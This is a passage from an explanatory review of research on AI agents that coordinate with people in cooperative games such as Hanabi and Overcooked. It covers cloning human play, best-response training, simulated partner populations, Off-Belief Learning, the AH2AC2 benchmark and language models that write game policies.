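The three-player clones are a severe case of distribution shift. The lowest score in the three-player records is 2, so no recorded team lost all its lives, but the clones lost all theirs in about seven out of ten games. They were trained on fewer than half as many games as the two-player clones, and a mistake by any of the three players could lead to more mistakes.

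A proxy can score higher without being human-like, so Dizdarević and colleagues looked for signs that the human conventions had survived. One three-player clone averaged 7.2 points with copies of itself and 18.9 with two proxies. A policy trained from the same clone without the penalty averaged 4.0 with copies of itself and only 6.9 with two proxies. Stronger partners would help any player somewhat, but the clone's much larger gain suggests that it and the proxies still interpret hints the same way.

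The proxies predicted people's moves less accurately than the clones did, by 4 percentage points in two-player games and 7 in three-player games. Some misses are harmless, because a Hanabi player often has several reasonable moves. In two-player games, the person's actual move was among the proxy's two most likely moves 82 per cent of the time and among its four most likely 95 per cent.

Two measures of playing style also matched closely. The first is how much players know about a card when they play it, from 0 (neither its colour nor its number) to 1 (both). In two-player games, people averaged 0.44 and the proxies averaged 0.43 and 0.44. The second is how often players give a hint when they have a hint token available. People did so on 47 per cent of such turns, and the proxies on 45 and 48 per cent. With three players, the proxies were within 0.03 of the human figures on both measures.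 But these are averages over whole games, so players who disagree about what a hint means could still have the same averages.

The researchers also reviewed one proxy game move by move and judged that 88 per cent of the moves followed the H-group conventions. Some errors looked human, such as a hint that would have been right in a slightly different situation. On three turns, though, a proxy made the less excusable error of not playing a blue 3 that its partner's hint had marked as playable. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the proxies still need to be validated in games with real people.

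All the hanab.live games follow the H-group conventions, so the proxies model one community. Dizdarević and colleagues reply that the records still contain a variety of styles, because the conventions are a large collection of techniques that players combine differently according to their skill. These styles all belong to the same system of conventions, however. The BoardGameArena collection, which Hu and colleagues did not filter, covers a wider range of players with fewer experts, and its much lower average score suggests how different those players are. A proxy trained only on hanab.live may misread a hint from someone who has never heard of the H-group.

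### Getting more from fewer games

Few cooperative tasks have 100,000 recorded games. When Dizdarević and colleagues trained two-player clones on 1,000 games, accuracy fell from 67 to 46 per cent. One way to make up for scarce data is to start from a program that can already do the task.

A clone's network normally starts with random weights, so in Overcooked-AI it has to learn from the human data both what a pot is for and how people differ from ideal cooks. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) instead starts the clone with the weights of an agent trained by self-play across a vast range of randomly generated kitchens. This method assumes that people act more like a good player than like a random one. The hanab.live proxies were trained in the opposite order, learning from people first and practising afterwards.

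A model can have a low average loss and still never finish the task. The ordinary clone scored zero in all five test kitchens, while the clone that started from self-play delivered soups, even though their cross-entropy losses were almost identical. The player they were imitating waited on more than half of all steps, so the ordinary clone achieved a low loss largely by predicting "wait".

The player they imitated was a program that Yang and colleagues had tuned partly to human data, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works on records of real people. The method also seems better suited to cooking games than to Hanabi, where an agent trained by self-play would start with private conventions that training on human data would have to undo.

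A newer approach adds information to existing game logs. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) starts from a psychological theory that silent self-talk comes between what people perceive and what they do. This could explain why two people act differently in the same situation, a difference that an ordinary clone can only treat as chance. The paper's system, MIMIC, uses self-talk as an extra input. This "inner speech" comes from a model that handles both images and text, not from the players. The model receives short animations of the recorded behaviour, eight at a time, and generates a thought for each that sets it apart from the others.

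The system converts each thought into a list of numbers and trains a clone to predict actions from both the observation and the thought. A second network learns to produce thoughts from recent images, so the clone can receive a new thought at regular intervals as it plays. A designer can also steer the clone by writing its first thought.

Trivedi and colleagues paired MIMIC with human proxies rather than people in Overcooked-AI. In Cramped Room, MIMIC averaged 152 points, compared with 116 for a clone of the same design without inner speech, a difference of nearly two soups per game. In Asymmetric Advantages, MIMIC averaged 228 points and the clone averaged 216.

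It is less clear that the content of the thoughts produces the gain. In a separate task, where a robot arm had to align a box, replacing the thoughts with random numbers still improved on the ordinary clone, though by less than MIMIC did. Trivedi and colleagues tested steering on the same task, and GPT-4o rated how well the arm's behaviour matched the written instructions at about 4 out of 5. But GPT-4o was also their main choice for writing the descriptions.

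## Does training with a model of people produce a better partner?

The quickest way to get an AI partner from a clone of human play is to use the clone itself, mistakes included. Researchers can instead train another agent to score as highly as possible when playing with the clone, which makes that agent a best response to it. A more recent approach generates many simulated partners by other means and uses human games to choose which ones the agent practises with.

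Finding a best response is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, because the clone never changes. Call the clone μ. When the agent takes action a in state s, the probability that the game moves to state s′ is

P_μ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

where b is the clone's action. For training purposes the partner is part of the kitchen, like a pot that takes 20 timesteps to cook. The algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest score J(π, μ), and it gives no credit for resembling a person. Suppose people often forget to fetch dishes. Two clones will both forget them, whereas a best response learns to fetch the dishes itself.

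### The 2019 experiment

Carroll and colleagues first tested this idea in Overcooked-AI. They recruited pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who played for about 1,200 timesteps in each kitchen. The team discarded games that ended early or scored below roughly what one person could have managed alone. This left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, few of which showed pairs failing to cooperate.

For each kitchen, the researchers trained five versions of the practice clone and five of the proxy, on separate games, and chose by hand a pair in which the proxy scored slightly higher. They wanted to mimic reality, where people usually outplay their clones.

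Training with the clone from the start often failed. If the clone was competent, it earned points by itself, and the agent learned to leave all the work to it. Carroll and colleagues therefore began with self-play, pairing the agent with a copy of itself, and gradually replaced the copy with the clone. In Cramped Room, the agent trained only with its copy for the first 500,000 timesteps. The clone's share then rose steadily until, at 3 million timesteps, it was the only partner. This gradual switch wasn't needed in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can score alone.

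The team compared the best response with several other agents:

| Agent | How it prepared for its partner |
|---|---|
| Self-play | Practised with its own copy |
| Population-based training | Practised in a group of three agents, in which altered copies of the best regularly replaced the worst |
| Joint planner | Computed the best plan for both cooks, and replanned after every step |
| Clone | Imitated people, with no further training |
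| Best response | Practised with the practice clone |
| Planner with a human model | Planned around the practice clone's predicted moves |
| "Gold standard" | Practised with, or planned around, the proxy used in the test |

The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with partners like themselves but struggled to match even the clone when paired with the proxy. The best response did better than all three and came closer to the gold standard, which no developer could build in practice because building it requires having the test partner in advance.

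Carroll and colleagues also watched the games for possible reasons for the difference. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot, and would wait for soup from it while its partner was filling the bottom one. The best response had learned to use both pots. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually travelled in only one direction and kept colliding with anyone coming the other way. The best response took the shorter route when carrying a dish to the pot, but when carrying onions it tended to adapt to its partner's choice of direction.

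### Sixty people

Carroll and colleagues then tested three of the agents (self-play, population-trained and best response) with 60 people from Mechanical Turk. Each person played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The team later improved the training settings but reran only the tests with the proxy, so the results with people come from earlier versions of the agents. The best response scored higher than the self-play and population-trained agents in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Across all kitchens, its lead over both was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against population-based training). In some kitchens it also outscored pairs of people. The clone was not tested with people, but Carroll and colleagues reason that it would have scored lower than the best response in those kitchens, since an imitator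 seldom does better than the people it learned from.

The evidence for a lead over self-play depends on which games are counted. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games in which the person did nothing, the game stopped early, or the person seemed more interested in provoking the agent than in making soup. When they included these games, the lead over population-based training held, but the p-value for the lead over self-play rose to 0.06. It is reasonable to exclude people who aren't trying, but the players knew that their partner was an AI, and some customers of a real product would test its limits too.

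The advantage was also smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues guess that this is because people adapt, though the older training settings may have contributed. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried its soup along one route, even when someone was in the way. People worked this out and moved. The proxy could not learn to do this, so testing with it understated how well the self-play agent did with people. For the same reason, the best response never learned to take advantage of a partner who adjusts.

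### When the model is wrong

A best response to a perfect model of a person is, by definition, the best possible partner for that person. With an imperfect model, the damage depends on where the errors are. Let H be the person and M the model, and suppose that M never misjudges the score of any policy by more than ε points. Let π_M be the best response to the model and π_H the best response to the person. Then

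J(π_M, H) ≥ J(π_M, M) − ε ≥ J(π_H, M) − ε ≥ J(π_H, H) − 2ε

The middle step holds because no policy scores higher with M than π_M does. So training the agent with the model instead of the person lowers its score by at most 2ε.

Predicting how people would respond to any policy, however unusual, is demanding. Because of distribution shift, a clone can predict ordinary play well and still be badly wrong about how people would react to something strange. Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because it favors whatever behavior scores highly with the clone, including behavior whose score is inflated by the clone's errors.

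A rough model can still help if it gets the broad range of behaviour right. An agent can learn that cooks use both pots and walk round the ring in both directions without predicting each step they take. In Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, where Carroll and colleagues judged that the clones were good and training went well, the best response beat the self-play methods and the human pairs. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clones played much worse than people, so the agent trained with a partner quite unlike the one it later got, and gained less.

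The planning experiments show how badly a planner can do with an incorrect model of its partner. They covered only two kitchens because planning was too slow in the others. The joint planner did very well with a copy of itself but poorly with the proxy, partly because its plans relied on perfectly efficient movement and the proxy was much slower. A planner that was given the proxy's exact policy did far better. But a planner that used the practice clone to predict the proxy often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing.

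To keep the computation manageable, both cooks in the planning tests always chose their most likely or best action. If the planner waits for its partner to step aside and the partner stays put, both face the same situation at the next step and make the same choices again. The reinforcement-learning agent practised with a clone that chose actions at random according to their probabilities, which gave it experience of unexpected behaviour from a partner.

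### Keeping a best response close to human play

In Hanabi, an agent can exploit a clone more subtly, by learning that some odd hint happens to make the clone play the right card. The hint then works as a private code, much like the ones that arise in self-play, except that only the agent invented it. Hu and colleagues suspected that their own best-response agent did this, because it averaged 23.2 points with the clone, which seemed too high when the clone scored only 19.7 with a copy of itself.

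Their remedy was to hold the agent close to human play while it trained, with the same kind of penalty that they had used in search. At each turn it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ · log clone(a | h)

where Q(a) is the score the agent expects after action a, and λ is 0.1. Suppose people in some position give a normal hint half the time and an odd one 0.5 per cent of the time. The odd hint is 100 times rarer, which costs it 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46 points. If the clone's quirks make it look 0.3 points better, the agent gives the normal hint anyway.

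This agent also practised with their clone of several skill levels, and in real games it searched ahead before moving, to catch disastrous mistakes in unfamiliar positions. Hu and colleagues compared it with an ordinary best response in games with 56 people of varied ability. Each person also played with a human expert who had spent more than 500 hours on Hanabi. Nobody could chat or practise beforehand, and the software hid which partners were AI. These are the average scores, with zero for losing all three lives:

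| Players | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With the agent held close to human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

When paired with strangers, both agents averaged higher scores than the experts did. But the overall averages have standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points, so a lead of two or three points is not conclusive. The breakdown by skill is easier to interpret. Experts did very well with each other because they share conventions, and badly with beginners, who don't know those conventions. The agents had learned from games on BoardGameArena, where few players are experts.

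The first experiment found no clear difference between the two agents, so Hu and colleagues invited experts to play up to 20 games, alternating between them. The agent held close to human play averaged 22.2 points over 113 games, and the ordinary best response averaged 21.2 over 111. The first had perfect scores in 32 per cent of its games and the second in 23 per cent. Neither difference reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.097 and p = 0.058), and the experiment can't show which of the three changes was responsible for any improvement.

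More human data also makes a clone harder to exploit. When paired with the two-player Hanabi proxies of Dizdarević and colleagues, a best response averaged 19.4 points if it had trained with a clone built from the small public dataset, and 22.6 if the clone was built from the full collection. The public-data clone averaged only 2.1, so even a very poor partner can be useful to train with. The proxies also derive from the full collection, which probably inflates the higher score.

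### Using human games to choose practice partners

A single clone blends everyone in the data into one average player. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes GAMMA, a method that gives the agent a different partner in every game. GAMMA uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data and reconstruct it.

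The encoder reads a recorded game and reduces one player's style to a point z, a list of 16 numbers. The decoder takes z and the game so far and predicts that player's next action. Training minimises

−Σ_t log p(a_t | z, h_t) + β · KL(q(z | τ)‖N(0, I))

The first term is the cloning loss, with the style as an extra input. In the second term, q(z | τ) is the encoder's estimate of the style behind trajectory τ, and N(0, I) is a standard bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. This term packs the styles around zero, so that a point drawn at random should correspond to a plausible player. Points between two recorded players' styles give intermediate styles that nobody in the data used.

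Liang and colleagues trained this model mostly on games between simulated agents, which are easy to produce (100,000 games for each dataset). Before each practice game, they drew a new z and used the decoder as a partner with that style. They used reinforcement learning to train the agent to do well across all of these partners.

A small number of human games can then shift the practice towards human-like partners. The researchers ran the human games through the encoder, averaged the points to get a centre z̄, and drew partners from N(z̄, I) instead. They also retrained part of the model on the human games. This is much less demanding than learning to play from the human games alone, because the model has already learned to cook from the simulated games. Moving the centre is a crude adjustment, however, because it doesn't change the shape of the distribution. If people fell into two distinct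 groups, many of the sampled partners would resemble neither.

In the human study, 80 people recruited on Prolific played one-minute games with nine agents in random order. The games took place in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and the new Multi-strategy Counter. The new kitchen offers both onion and tomato soup, and adding the wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and Maximum Entropy Population (MEP), three of the sources of practice partners, are existing methods for producing varied groups of simulated agents. "Direct" means the agent practised with those simulated agents, or with an ordinary clone when the source was human games. "Generated" means it practised with GAMMA's partners.

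| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generated | Multi-strategy Counter, direct | Multi-strategy Counter, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human games | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP and human games | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

The combination of simulated and human games scored highest in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues put its lead over the most competitive earlier methods at 60 and 43 per cent, but their own scores don't support those figures. The lead was about 20 per cent over MEP, the strongest earlier method in Counter Circuit, and about 9 per cent over the best response to a clone, the strongest in Multi-strategy Counter. The 9 per cent lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.426).

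The effect of the human games is clearer in the two agents whose partners GAMMA generated from MEP. Adding human games raised the score from 81.1 to 91.1 in Counter Circuit and from 88.3 to 93.1 in the new kitchen. The first gain is nearly three times its standard error, but the second is only slightly larger than its own. The human data for these kitchens consisted of 15 long games and 38 shorter ones, so even the smaller gain, if real, would have required little data.

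Generated partners did not always help. When human games were the only data, they lowered the score in the new kitchen, though not significantly. CoMeDi's simulated agents never learned to use tomatoes, so GAMMA had no tomato strategies to learn from, and its agent still played poorly. Relying too heavily on a few human games was also risky. In an earlier round of tests with people, the agent scored 104 in the new kitchen when the researchers retrained only the decoder on human games, and 34 when they retrained the encoder too. They attributed the lower score to overfitting, which a stronger β penalty largely fixed.

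The players' comments fit the idea that a best response inherits the limits of the clone it trained with. One player complained that the agent trained with a clone "did everything by himself" and ignored the onions the player had put on the counter. However, in the new kitchen, people rated the agent that practised with GAMMA's human-only partners more favourably than the ordinary best response, which scored higher.

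### Hanabi games played by language models

Two newer Hanabi datasets, HanabiLogs and HanabiRewards, do not extend this evidence to language models, because language models played all the games in them. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) released both datasets in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* and used them to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. HanabiLogs contains 1,520 games, with the prompt and response for each move. HanabiRewards contains 560 games in which a language model also rated every available move from −1 to 1. The researchers also collected scores from 80,699 human games, but only to compare them with the models' scores.

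Supervised training on games by two stronger models, o3 and Grok-3-mini, raised the small model's average score from about 4.8 points out of 25 to 5.8, an increase of about 21 per cent. Reinforcement learning with the move ratings brought the average to about 12.3, which was 156 per cent above the original score but still about 3 points behind the larger model o4-mini. The percentages make the improvement in play sound larger than it was because the original score was so low. These averages come from 20 games, and teams that lost all their lives kept their points.

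Imitation again improved the model less than training for good outcomes, although the two methods used different data. In the Hanabi tests, copies of the same model played every seat, so the gains are improvements in self-play. The trained model also won more often in a game where ten copies had to guess numbers that added up to a hidden total (73 per cent of games, up from 61, in the first of two runs). Ramesh and colleagues did not test whether it had become a better partner for a person.

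### What happened to the 2019 conclusion

Carroll and colleagues concluded that an AI partner should account for real human behaviour during training, and that training with even a simple clone of that behaviour was better than assuming the partner would act like the AI itself. Their warning about ordinary self-play still largely holds, but later work has shown that there are ways to address the problem without human data.

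The most direct challenge came from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021). In a study with 114 people, its Fictitious Co-Play agent, trained with a varied group of simulated partners, outperformed an agent trained to play as well as possible with a clone of human players. However, that clone had little data to learn from, since the team recorded five human games per kitchen and used half of that data to train it.

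The GAMMA study found the reverse. The best response to a clone scored about twice as much as Fictitious Co-Play in Counter Circuit and about two and a half times as much in the new kitchen. The simulated group had 24 partners, compared with 96 in the study by Strouse and colleagues. Neither result shows which kind of training is better in general, because each depends on how much effort went into the clone and the simulated group.

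Carroll and colleagues had themselves questioned whether the gain came from the clone's resemblance to people. A clone behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, so practising with it exposes an agent to more situations, and that variety alone might have produced the gain. They thought this unlikely, since population-based training was supposed to provide variety and had not helped. But they proposed testing the idea by training one agent on arbitrary kitchens to see whether self-play then becomes viable.

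Other researchers have since trained agents through self-play across many kitchens, and those agents work well with people, according to Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Their own agent practised with varied simulated partners in thousands of generated kitchens and used no human data. They tested it with 73 people in two kitchens it had never seen, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. It outscored five other agents, four of which had trained in those two kitchens. This makes variety a much stronger explanation than it seemed in 2019. But the study included no agent trained on human games, so it can't show whether human data would still help an agent trained with that much variety.

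## Can an agent learn to work with people without their data?

Records of human play let an agent practice with partners unlike itself and learn from examples of the conventions people use, which ordinary self-play does not. The argument for training without these records is that simulated partners can supply the variety, and that an agent can avoid private conventions by playing in ways a stranger could work out. This would avoid the cost and privacy problems of collecting human games, and the agent would not pick up the habits of the particular players recorded.

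### Practising with many simulated partners

Strouse and colleagues designed Fictitious Co-Play to provide the variety. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting weights. Because the agents trained separately, they could settle on different habits, such as which way to step when two cooks come face to face. The researchers saved each agent before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end. This produced 96 partners, ranging from complete novices to experts, with no extra training.

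A new agent then practised with all 96 partners and learned a best response to the whole group. The partners' policies stayed fixed, so only the new agent adapted. Its network had a memory, so it could adjust to what its current partner was doing.

Practising with the weaker past versions greatly improved the agent's teamwork. When the test partner was a clone of human players, the team delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game if the agent had practised with both past and finished versions, and 4.7 if it had practised only with finished ones. With an untrained partner, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0.

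In the 2021 study, each of the 114 participants played 20 one-minute games of Overcooked with a mixture of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with the self-play, population-trained or clone-trained agents (p < 0.001 for each comparison), and people preferred it to all three. Two differences in the game logs may help explain these results. Like people, the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both cooking pots about equally, while the others strongly favoured one. It also spent more time moving than the other agents in four of the five kitchens, probably because it got into fewer stand-offs.

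The study showed that an agent can be a good partner in a simple kitchen game without training on human gameplay. For other tasks, Strouse and colleagues warned that a complex game might need an unrealistically large group of practice partners, and that the method depends on having a score that reflects how people approach the task.

### Ignoring arbitrary differences

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, discourages an agent from adopting conventions that a stranger couldn't guess. The agent still trains with a copy of itself, but the training program randomly relabels the game for the copy in ways that leave the rules unchanged. If φ is one of these relabellings, the agent maximises

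J_OP(π) = E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where π₁ and π₂ are the policies for the two seats and E_φ is the average over all the relabellings.

In the ten-lever game, the program shuffles the nine interchangeable levers for the agent's copy, so the agent rarely matches the copy by choosing one of them. Shuffling doesn't affect the 0.9 lever, so the agent learns to pull that one.

In Hanabi, the program shuffles the five colours. A code in which "red" means "play your newest card" then stops working, because the partner may see red as blue. Adding Other-Play raised the average cross-play score of one type of agent from 2.52 to 15.32 points and left its self-play score almost unchanged. When the agents also learned to predict which of their own cards were playable, their cross-play score rose from 17.65 to 22.07. Some private codes still worked. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your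 fifth card", which works whatever the colours are called.

Hu and colleagues also tried the method with 20 members of a board-game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. These averages include points from games in which the team lost all its lives, which happened in 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two (p = 0.004).

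The designer has to tell the program which differences are arbitrary. This is easy for five interchangeable colours, but much harder for a task such as driving or nursing, where nobody has a complete list of such differences.

### Taking past moves literally

A small game called Cat & Dog shows how an agent can avoid conventions without such a list. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, who is behind a wall, tries to guess which. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, remove the wall and lose 5 points, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob earns 10 points for a correct guess, loses 10 for a wrong one, and earns half a point if he declines to guess. These payoffs are from the version of the game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026).

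If Alice and Bob have agreed that "on" means cat, they earn 10. If they are strangers, Bob cannot know what the light means, so Alice should remove the wall for a guaranteed 5.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, proposed a training method that leads to this cautious choice. The agent interprets every past move as if a fixed policy π₀ had made it, but assumes that everyone will follow the policy it is learning, π₁, from now on. The value of what a player has seen so far, h, is

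V(h) = Σ_x P(x | h, π₀) · V(x; π₁)

where x is any complete history of the game, including the hidden parts, that fits what the player has seen.

At the first level, π₀ moves at random. A random player would switch on the light just as often for a cat as for a dog, so Bob learns nothing from the light and should decline to guess. Alice can expect only half a point from using the light, but 5 from removing the wall, because Bob will then see the animal and guess correctly. An agent that learned a best response to a random partner would instead expect Bob to guess at random even after seeing the animal, so it would end the game for 1 point.

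In Hanabi, a first-level agent told "this card is green" concludes only that the card is green. It still gives useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on them. Such agents averaged 20.92 points in self-play, which shows how well players can do without conventions.

Separate training runs should also arrive at the same policy, because a fixed π₀ determines what a player believes at every point. Those beliefs determine how good each final move is, then each move before it, and so on back to the start. In ordinary self-play, what a hint means depends on the policy the agents are still learning, so different runs can settle on different meanings.

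The method can then add inference about partners. A second-level agent interprets past moves as if a first-level agent had made them. It expects hints to be useful, and if its partner passes up an apparently good move, it infers that the partner knows something it doesn't. Each higher level interprets moves as if the level below had made them. Hu and colleagues found that second-level and higher agents worked better with a clone of human players than first-level agents did.

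### A thousand games with hidden partners

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2) compares these methods in Hanabi under the same rules. Dizdarević and colleagues use human proxies that stand in for hanab.live players, and keep them on their own server. A team registers its experiment in advance and receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games. The agent sees only what a Hanabi player would see, and the organisers publish its mean and median scores. Developers therefore can't train on the proxies or report only the best of many attempts.

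These were the main two-player results in 2025:

| Agent | Human games used | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning (level 4) | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| Clone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 |
| Best response to a clone, outside the data limit | Full collection | 22.59 | 23 |

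Fictitious Co-Play did much worse here than its success in Overcooked might suggest. Dizdarević and colleagues trained it with 144 partners (36 agents, each saved at four stages), which may be far too few to cover the range of conventions possible in Hanabi. Other-Play's median score was five points above its mean, so it probably coordinated well in many games and lost all its lives in many others.

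The amount of data made a large difference. Off-Belief Learning, which used no human games, beat the best agent trained on 1,858 games by 1.6 points, but scored 1.6 points less than an agent trained as a best response to a clone of human play built from the full collection of about 100,000 games. The number of games needed to match Off-Belief Learning could be anywhere between those sizes, because the leaderboard has no results for intermediate amounts. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that existing methods make poor use of small human datasets.

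However, the score of 22.59 is probably inflated, because that agent and the proxies learned from the same games. The 1,858 public games also come from the same community, which should have helped the agents trained on them. This makes Off-Belief Learning's lead over those agents more impressive.

The comparison is incomplete for the three-player version because Dizdarević and colleagues had no Off-Belief Learning agent trained for it. The best response to the clone trained on the full collection averaged 18.80, and no agent within the data limit reached 15.

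### Language models that write policies

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues reported a different way to produce partners without training on game logs. They gave a large language model a description of a game, tools for writing and running code, and two hours to write a policy. In the official test games, each draft played with a copy of itself, but the model could also write other partners to test the draft with. The researchers told the model that its finished policy would play with policies from other, independent runs, so a high self-play score was not the goal. The finished policy is an ordinary program that runs without the language model.

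Each model produced six policies from scratch for each game, each time from differently worded instructions. Chirra and colleagues then paired policies from separate runs for 1,024 games.

One of the games was Overcooked V2, the harder successor to Overcooked-AI. Each cook sees only part of the kitchen, the required recipe changes, and serving the wrong soup costs 20 points. In the "demo" kitchens, a cook who can't see the recipe can infer it from the ingredient their partner puts in the pot. In the "grounded" kitchens, pressing a button displays it for a fee of 5 points. In the "test-time" kitchens, the cooks have to invent a code as they play. These are the average cross-play scores for two of the models, beside the best of the six earlier methods in each kitchen:

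| Kitchen | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo, simple | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo, wide | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded, simple | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 23 | 177 | 218 |

Gains were largest in the test-time kitchens, and the code shows how the policies established a signal. GPT-6 Astra wrote a policy that, when it knows the recipe, places a marker on a counter and records which ingredient its partner then adds to the pot. It reuses markers that produced the right ingredient and tries another if nothing happens. When it is the one cooking, it treats a marker that changes after cooking has begun as a sign that it is making the wrong soup. Claude Fable 5.1 tested one of its drafts with partners it had written itself, including some that worked at half speed. Fictitious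 Co-Play provides similar variety, but these partners were chosen to expose particular weaknesses.

Yokai is a cooperative game in which players look privately at face-down cards, move them into groups of the same colour and leave hints. In the nine-card version with perfect memory, GPT-6 Astra's policies averaged 7.3 points in cross-play, compared with 4.8 for the best earlier method. With imperfect memory, Claude Fable 5.1's policies scored 6.9, compared with 0.3 for the best earlier method. Human pairs averaged 5.7 in that version, but over only 25 games.

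Policies written by different companies' models also worked well together. Model quality mattered a great deal. Policies written by GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, averaged only 8 and 4 points in the two test-time kitchens. Testing and revising also helped, and the final policies had higher average cross-play scores than the first drafts in all 30 comparisons, across three models and ten games or kitchens.

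### Written conventions instead of game logs

These policies were weaker in Hanabi, where Claude Fable 5.1's averaged 19.50 points in cross-play and the best reinforcement-learning agents averaged over 24. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that tracks everything a long game implies about the hidden cards.

Chirra and colleagues tested whether text could replace game logs as a source of human conventions. They gave the models the guide to Level 1 of the H-group conventions, with worked examples. They then paired the policies with the AH2AC2 proxies and with the Will-Hanabi bot set to Level 1. Hobbyists wrote this bot to follow the H-group conventions.

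| Agent | With the AH2AC2 proxies | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning (level 4) | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no guide | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with guide | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no guide | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with guide | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra | 21.75 | 21.97 |

These scores are not comparable with the 2025 leaderboard because they come from a separate evaluation, in which even the proxies' self-play average was different.

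With the Will-Hanabi bot, the guide raised Claude Fable 5.1's score by more than five points, to just below the 21.05 that the bot averages with a copy of itself. Off-Belief Learning did very badly with this bot. Its level-4 agent draws inferences from its partner's hints, but it builds them up from literal meanings and never learns the bot's H-group conventions.

With the AH2AC2 proxies, the guide made little difference. Claude Fable 5.1's score fell by 1.17 points, only about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference, while GPT-6 Astra's rose slightly. A possible explanation is that the guide describes exactly the rules that the Will-Hanabi bot follows, whereas the proxies learned from the game logs of people who mixed basic and advanced conventions and sometimes broke them, habits that a beginners' guide leaves out.

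The guide did teach the models a fairly subtle move, the finesse, in which a hint to one player prompts another to play an unseen card. In three-player games, policies that GPT-6.1 Sol wrote without the guide never carried out a finesse. Policies it wrote with the guide completed one in 43 per cent of the situations that allowed it, compared with 48 per cent for the Will-Hanabi bot.

To combine written conventions with the strength of reinforcement learning, Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network through self-play while holding it close to the written policy. The network minimises

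L_SP + λ · L_CE

where L_SP is the self-play loss, L_CE is the cross-entropy loss for predicting the move that the written policy would make, and λ is 0.2. Dizdarević and colleagues built their proxies in much the same way, except that they held the network close to a clone of human players. Here, a program based on a written guide takes the clone's place.

The hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra's policies scored 21.75 with the proxies, two points higher than Off-Belief Learning in the same evaluation. With the Will-Hanabi bot, it scored higher than the bot does with a copy of itself. But Chirra and colleagues tested hybrids only with the guide, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the conventions and how much from staying close to any sensible program.

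Dizdarević and colleagues had tried supplying conventions as text in 2025, by asking the language model DeepSeek-R1 to choose each move itself. A description of the H-group conventions raised its two-player average on their leaderboard from 5.43 to 9.91, though over only 100 games. The conventions helped here too, but the model was still a poor partner with them.

### Why earlier language models failed

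Hayler and colleagues found that somewhat older language models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, coordinated badly even in tiny games. Some models chose each move, while others wrote a policy in one attempt without testing it.

In one game of Cat & Dog, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini chose "on" to mean cat because this seemed the usual convention, although neither meaning was better according to its reasoning. In GPT-5.2's reasoning, the natural convention was "on" for dog. The pair lost 10 points when they could have had a guaranteed 5.

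Small changes to the description altered the models' choices. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time in the original game, but only about 5 per cent when the instructions described its partner as an identical copy. Some models relied on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English but *Hund* before *Katze* in German.

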